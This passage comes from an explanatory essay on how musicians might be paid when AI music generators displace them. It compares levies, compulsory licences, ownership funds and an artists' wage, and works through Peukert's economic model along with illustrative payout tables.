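The United States adopted a narrow version in 1992 with the Audio Home Recording Act, which charges 2% on digital audio recorders and 3% on blank media for them, and reserves 4% of the recording side's money for session players and singers. The levy raised little money. The law did not cover ordinary computers, and in 1999 an appeals court ruled that it did not cover an early MP3 player either, so the income dwindled as people changed how they copied music. A levy on "AI music generators" could fail in the same way if people began making songs with general-purpose chatbots that the law did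 not mention.

In 2014 the British government legalised private copying without any payment to musicians because it considered the harm insignificant. Musicians' organisations challenged the decision, and in 2015 the High Court struck it down because the evidence did not support it. Campaigners now want manufacturers to pay a small part of the price of each device into a "Smart Fund". Jacques and Flynn cite evidence that devices do not cost noticeably more in countries with such levies.

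### Charging AI firms

Jacques and Flynn, who teach at the University of Liverpool, model their proposed AI-royalty fund on the 1940s fund. AI services would pay either according to the songs people generate in Britain, which the firms could identify from IP addresses, or a share of their British subscription revenue. Very small firms might be exempt. A trust run by British musicians' organisations would spend the money on grants, favouring genres that AI-generated music is most likely to replace and talented people who struggle to get noticed online. Jacques and Flynn leave the rate open.

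*Protecting human creativity in AI-generated music through effective licensing* (Jacques and Flynn, 2024) adds two licences to the fund. AI firms would need one to train on copyright works. People who make money from generated songs would need the other, and would pay rights holders a share of their income, as they would for a cover version. The comparison is weak because a cover has a known songwriter, while a generated techno track may not resemble any particular song. The fund would be the only sensible recipient for most of that money. Rights holders could still sue over an output that closely copied their work.

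A December 2025 working paper from India's government proposes a compulsory licence that would let AI developers train on copyright works in return for a share of their revenue. A government-appointed committee would set the rate, and rights holders could not withhold their work. Collecting bodies would pay only registered rights holders, so a folk musician with no registered rights would receive nothing. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* criticises the plan for leaving out the wider commons.

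The Indian plan has stalled. Its committee promised a second paper within two months, but the paper was still not ready in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026). Meanwhile, the Delhi High Court has ruled on a news agency's case against OpenAI. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls the ruling the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. The court held that such models would be uneconomic if developers needed licences from many sources, according to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. A single compulsory licence would avoid that difficulty, but developers will resist paying a royalty if the courts allow them to train without one.

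Two other proposals leave rights holders more choice. Pasquale and Sun (2024) would require AI providers to remove the works of people who object and have documented an infringement, and would share the proceeds of a levy among those who do not object. *Creative Sovereignty as National Security* (2026), a British proposal, would let developers either negotiate licences directly or pay a levy on major training runs and heavy use of their models. An independent trust would distribute the levy. Training a music generator takes far less computing power than training a leading chatbot, so a levy only on major training runs might not cover Suno.

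### Owning a share

In an ownership fund, musicians would receive part of an AI firm's equity instead of part of its revenue. A 5% stake in Suno would have been worth $270 million at its June 2026 valuation. A 10% levy on its $300 million of yearly revenue would take nine years to raise that much. The firm's other shareholders would bear the cost of the fund, because their shares would be worth less.

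The fund could not spend that $270 million unless it sold the shares or Suno paid dividends, and the stake could become worthless if Suno lost in court. But the stake would act as a kind of insurance, since it would gain most if generated music took over much of the market. Musicians would then have a financial interest in the success of a firm that replaces them. Labels with AI licences have the same conflict of interest, but a fund could at least let musicians decide how to vote the shares and spend the gains.

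A small arts project has tried collective control of training data. For a 2024 exhibition at London's Serpentine gallery, the artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst recorded choirs from around Britain, trained AI models on the recordings and worked with the gallery on a data trust through which the singers could govern the recordings' use. The choirs knew what they were singing for, so consent was far easier to obtain than it would be for millions of old records. But the project was not a commercial music service, so it provides little evidence about how a trust would divide income.

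### A wage instead of a royalty

In their Verso Books essay, Parker and Goldenfein argue that artists should receive a basic income for their work, paid partly by AI firms. A public commission or another collectively governed body would set the amount and publish its method. They want musicians to bargain as workers rather than as property owners.

They also support the Living Wage for Musicians bill, which the campaign group United Musicians and Allied Workers announced in March 2024. It would create a new royalty that streaming services pay directly to artists, outside their label contracts. The 2024 version would have added a charge to subscriptions, taken 10% of the services' other revenue, and capped what one track could earn in a month. The group had earlier demanded a penny per stream, or $10,000 per million streams, compared with an average it put at $0.0038, or $3,800 per million.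 The bill has not become law, and its royalty would come from streaming services, not AI firms.

Parker and Goldenfein also mention public support for artists in France, Ireland and Norway. French performers qualify for special unemployment benefit once they have worked 507 hours in a year, so a musician who lost bookings to AI could lose the benefit as well. Ireland's pilot basic income scheme, which began paying 2,000 artists €325 a week in 2022, has no such condition.

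The table compares the schemes.

| Scheme | Who pays, and on what | Who sets the rate | Who receives the money | Can a musician refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy-based trust fund | AI firms; base left open | Probably lawmakers | Musicians collectively | Payment does not depend on permission |
| Ownership fund | AI firms' shareholders, in equity | Lawmakers or negotiators | Musicians collectively | Payment does not depend on permission |
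| AI-royalty fund | AI services, on British use or subscriptions | Left open | Musicians who win grants | Rights holders would agree to training in return for revenue |
| India's compulsory licence | AI developers, on revenue | Government committee | Registered rights holders | No |
| Levy with an opt-out | AI providers; base left open | Probably lawmakers | Creators who do not object | Yes, after documenting an infringement |
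| Artists' wage | AI firms, and probably taxpayers | Public commission or similar body | Artists | Payment does not depend on permission |
| Living Wage bill | Streaming services and subscribers | Congress | Artists on streamed recordings | The bill does not deal with training |

### What a levy would pay each musician

A 10% levy on $300 million of yearly revenue would raise $30 million. Divided equally among 500,000 musicians, that is $60 each, or $54 if administration took a tenth. Either amount is much less than the fee for one lost jingle.

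| Levy | Money raised per year | Musicians eligible | Equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $300 million | $30 million | 500,000 | $60 |
| 5% | $15 million | 500,000 | $30 |
| 30%, the rate GEMA wants | $90 million | 500,000 | $180 |
| 10%, full-time musicians only | $30 million | 50,000 | $600 |
| 10%, a limited number of places | $30 million | 2,000 | $15,000 |
| 1% of Spotify's revenue | $165 million | 500,000 | $330 |

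The last row is based on the assumption that the roughly $11 billion Spotify paid out in 2025 was two-thirds of its revenue. A 1% charge on Spotify would raise more than five times as much as a 10% charge on Suno, so the choice of base can matter more than the rate. But the charge on Spotify would fall on a company that already pays for its music, and Spotify might try to recover the money by paying rights holders less. A levy on profits would be even riskier, because a fast-growing firm may not make a profit.

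The amount each person receives depends mostly on how many people are eligible. With 2,000 places, the same $30 million would provide an income close to the Irish one, but the fund's administrators would have to turn away 498,000 people, many of whom had also lost work.

Dividing the money by streams would concentrate it. Suppose 1% of the 500,000 musicians have 90% of the streams.

| Rule | Each of the top 5,000 | Each of the other 495,000 |
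|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | $60 | $60 |
| By streams | $5,400 | $6 |
| Half equally, half by streams | $2,730 | $33 |

Paying by streams would also miss session players, who usually have no streams in their own name, and composers whose commissions never reach Spotify. Equal shares would include them, but a full-time pianist would receive the same amount as someone who uploaded one song in 2019. The fund would need some test of professional work and a rule for artists who release both human-made and generated music.

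### How high should the fee be?

Peukert (2025), in *The economics of copyright and AI*, models this choice for the European Parliament. Peukert, an economist at the University of Lausanne, assumes that AI becomes less useful when it can train on fewer works or when the works are out of date:

value of AI = σ^γ × stock of existing works × μ^m

Here σ is the share of existing works that developers may use, and μ is the number of new works divided by the number needed to keep the collection fresh, capped at 1. The exponents γ and m control how much a shortage of each reduces AI's value. Peukert sets m at 0.5, so if new works fall to 80% of what is needed, AI loses about 11% of its value.

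A royalty pays for new works:

money for creators = (1 − administrative share) × royalty rate × AI revenue

Once the royalty pays for enough new works to bring μ up to 1, raising it further no longer improves AI and only raises prices and moves money from users to creators. Peukert therefore recommends a compulsory licence with the lowest royalty that keeps enough new work coming.

A fee that is slightly too high does less damage than one that is slightly too low. In the model, the loss grows with the square of the error when the fee is too high, but only in proportion to the error when it is too low. For example, if a fee one percentage point too high costs society $1 million and a fee one point too low costs $5 million, doubling the errors raises those losses to $4 million and $10 million. Regulators should therefore lean slightly towards a higher fee, although a very large overshoot would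 still be costly.

Peukert then puts numbers into the model, using American data on how much people value AI.

| Policy | Gain to users | Creators' gain after costs | Total gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence at the recommended rate | $96.7 billion | $0.003 billion | $98.8 billion |
| Voluntary licences, equal bargaining power | $54.9 billion | $32.2 billion | $84.6 billion |
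| Voluntary licences on the best terms for creators | $25.0 billion | $43.0 billion | $63.6 billion |

The compulsory licence comes out ahead because a dollar adds the same amount to the total whoever gets it. Creators as a group receive barely more than it costs them to make the extra works. Peukert intends this because he thinks copyright exists to encourage future works, not to insure income from old ones. A guitarist who played on records in the 1980s and has since retired would have no claim. Musicians who think AI firms owe them for what the firms have already taken can agree with the calculation and still oppose the licence.

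Peukert calls the recommended royalty modest, but his figures imply that it is about half of AI revenue. Administration costs $243 million, a tenth of the royalties, so the royalties come to about $2.4 billion. AI firms keep about $2.3 billion, roughly what they earned in the model before any royalty, so users pay nearly all of the royalty.

These numbers are a poor guide to setting a fee for music. Peukert warns that they are illustrations, not policy advice. They concern AI in general, and the estimate of how much creators cut back comes from a photography website, where uploads fell by about 21%. The model assumes that a song costs $1.64 to produce, less than a hundredth of the minimum fee for one British pop session player. It also assumes almost perfect competition between AI firms, whereas Suno is by far the best-known music generator. In the model, weak competition or high administrative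 costs can reduce the best royalty to nearly zero.

### Losing the right to refuse

Under a compulsory licence, a singer could not stop an AI firm from training on her records. An American appeals court raised a similar objection in 2001, when the file-sharing service Napster wanted to pay royalties and stay open. The court said this would force copyright owners to do business with a company that had profited from their work without permission.

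Peukert replies that owners who refuse ignore the harm to everyone else, because AI trained on an unrepresentative selection of works becomes biased and less useful. In his model, letting people opt out of unpaid training costs society $5.9 billion, or 7% of the total gain, even though only about 2% do so. That result depends on a parameter, γ, which he estimated from a dataset of images, and music may be different. Suno says it built version 6 without anything from Universal or Sony, whose catalogues make up far more than 2% of recorded music, and it was still able to sell the product.

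The argument also relies on refusal being a form of bargaining, but no royalty would satisfy musicians who object to imitation at any price. Pasquale and Sun's combination of a levy and an opt-out would respect their wishes better. It would still protect them less than asking permission first, because they would have to find out that a firm had used their work.

### Who really pays

AI firms could pass a levy on to their customers. To keep $10 from a subscriber after a 10% levy, Suno would have to charge $11.11. Jacques and Flynn expect higher subscription prices and fewer free services, but consider these acceptable in return for protecting musicians. They report that streaming services raised prices after France introduced a 1.2% charge on their revenue and Canada a 5% charge. Spotify also withdrew its support from two French festivals.

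A levy would also raise costs for musicians who use AI. The legal scholar Martin Senftleben, who proposed a levy managed by collecting societies, has considered exempting people who use AI to make their own creative work. Such an exemption would be hard to enforce, since a songwriter and a spammer can have the same subscription. The higher price would do little to win back commissions, because an extra £1 on a £10 subscription would hardly matter to an advertiser whose alternative is a £500 composer.

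Payments to creators could even speed up their replacement. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells both human work and content from its own AI, as Shutterstock does with pictures. Suppose a music library worked like this, and one of its less popular composers needed $800 a year to stay. If the library did not pay for training, it would have to price her tracks low enough to earn her $800 in sales, or she would leave and take her training data with her. If it paid her $900 from its AI revenue, she would stay and be $100 better off, but the library could then raise the price of human music until all her customers switched to AI.

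In the model, both creators earn more when the platform pays for training, but consumers lose, and the AI is no better or cheaper than before. The result depends on one company selling both human and AI music, so it fits a stock library better than Suno, which sells no human recordings. It also depends on the composer's power to withdraw. Under a compulsory licence she could not withdraw, so the library would have no reason to protect her sales.

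Luo and colleagues also compare ways of sharing the AI revenue. Equal shares keep the less popular creator on the platform even when her work adds little to the AI. If payment depends on how much each creator's work improves the AI, she may earn too little to stay. So a fund that wants to keep many kinds of musician working has a reason to prefer equal shares for at least part of its money.

### Borders

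A country can charge a foreign AI firm a levy on its local sales. Britain already takes 2% of the revenue that search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. Suno could not avoid a similar levy by training its models in America, but the levy would raise less than one on all of Suno's sales. If British subscribers spent $20 million a year on Suno, a 10% levy would raise $2 million.

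That money would probably go to British musicians, although the training recordings came from all over the world. A reggae producer in Kingston would depend on Jamaica having its own levy, or on richer countries agreeing to share. Levies on home copying have the same problem. British musicians risk losing payments from countries with such levies, because Britain has no levy to offer in return.

### Who controls the money

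Governments could set the rate too low, as Britain in effect did in 2014 when it legalised private copying without a levy. Peukert would have an independent authority set the rate and review it regularly. Courts can also correct a government that ignores the evidence, but in the British case this only restored the old ban on private copying, and musicians received no money.

Whoever distributes the money may favour some musicians over others. Jacques and Flynn do not want collecting societies to do it, because the societies act only for their members, tend to favour popular artists and can put total revenue ahead of fair shares. They also spend part of what they collect on administration, an average of 10.1% at the 19 European societies for which Peukert found figures. He identified 163 societies in all, so the average across all of them could be quite different. He regards the societies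 as second best to automated systems.

A trust run by musicians' organisations might put their members first, and its grants would favour people who are good at filling in applications. Ireland avoided some of these problems by choosing its 2,000 artists at random from eligible applicants, but officials still had to decide who counted as an artist.
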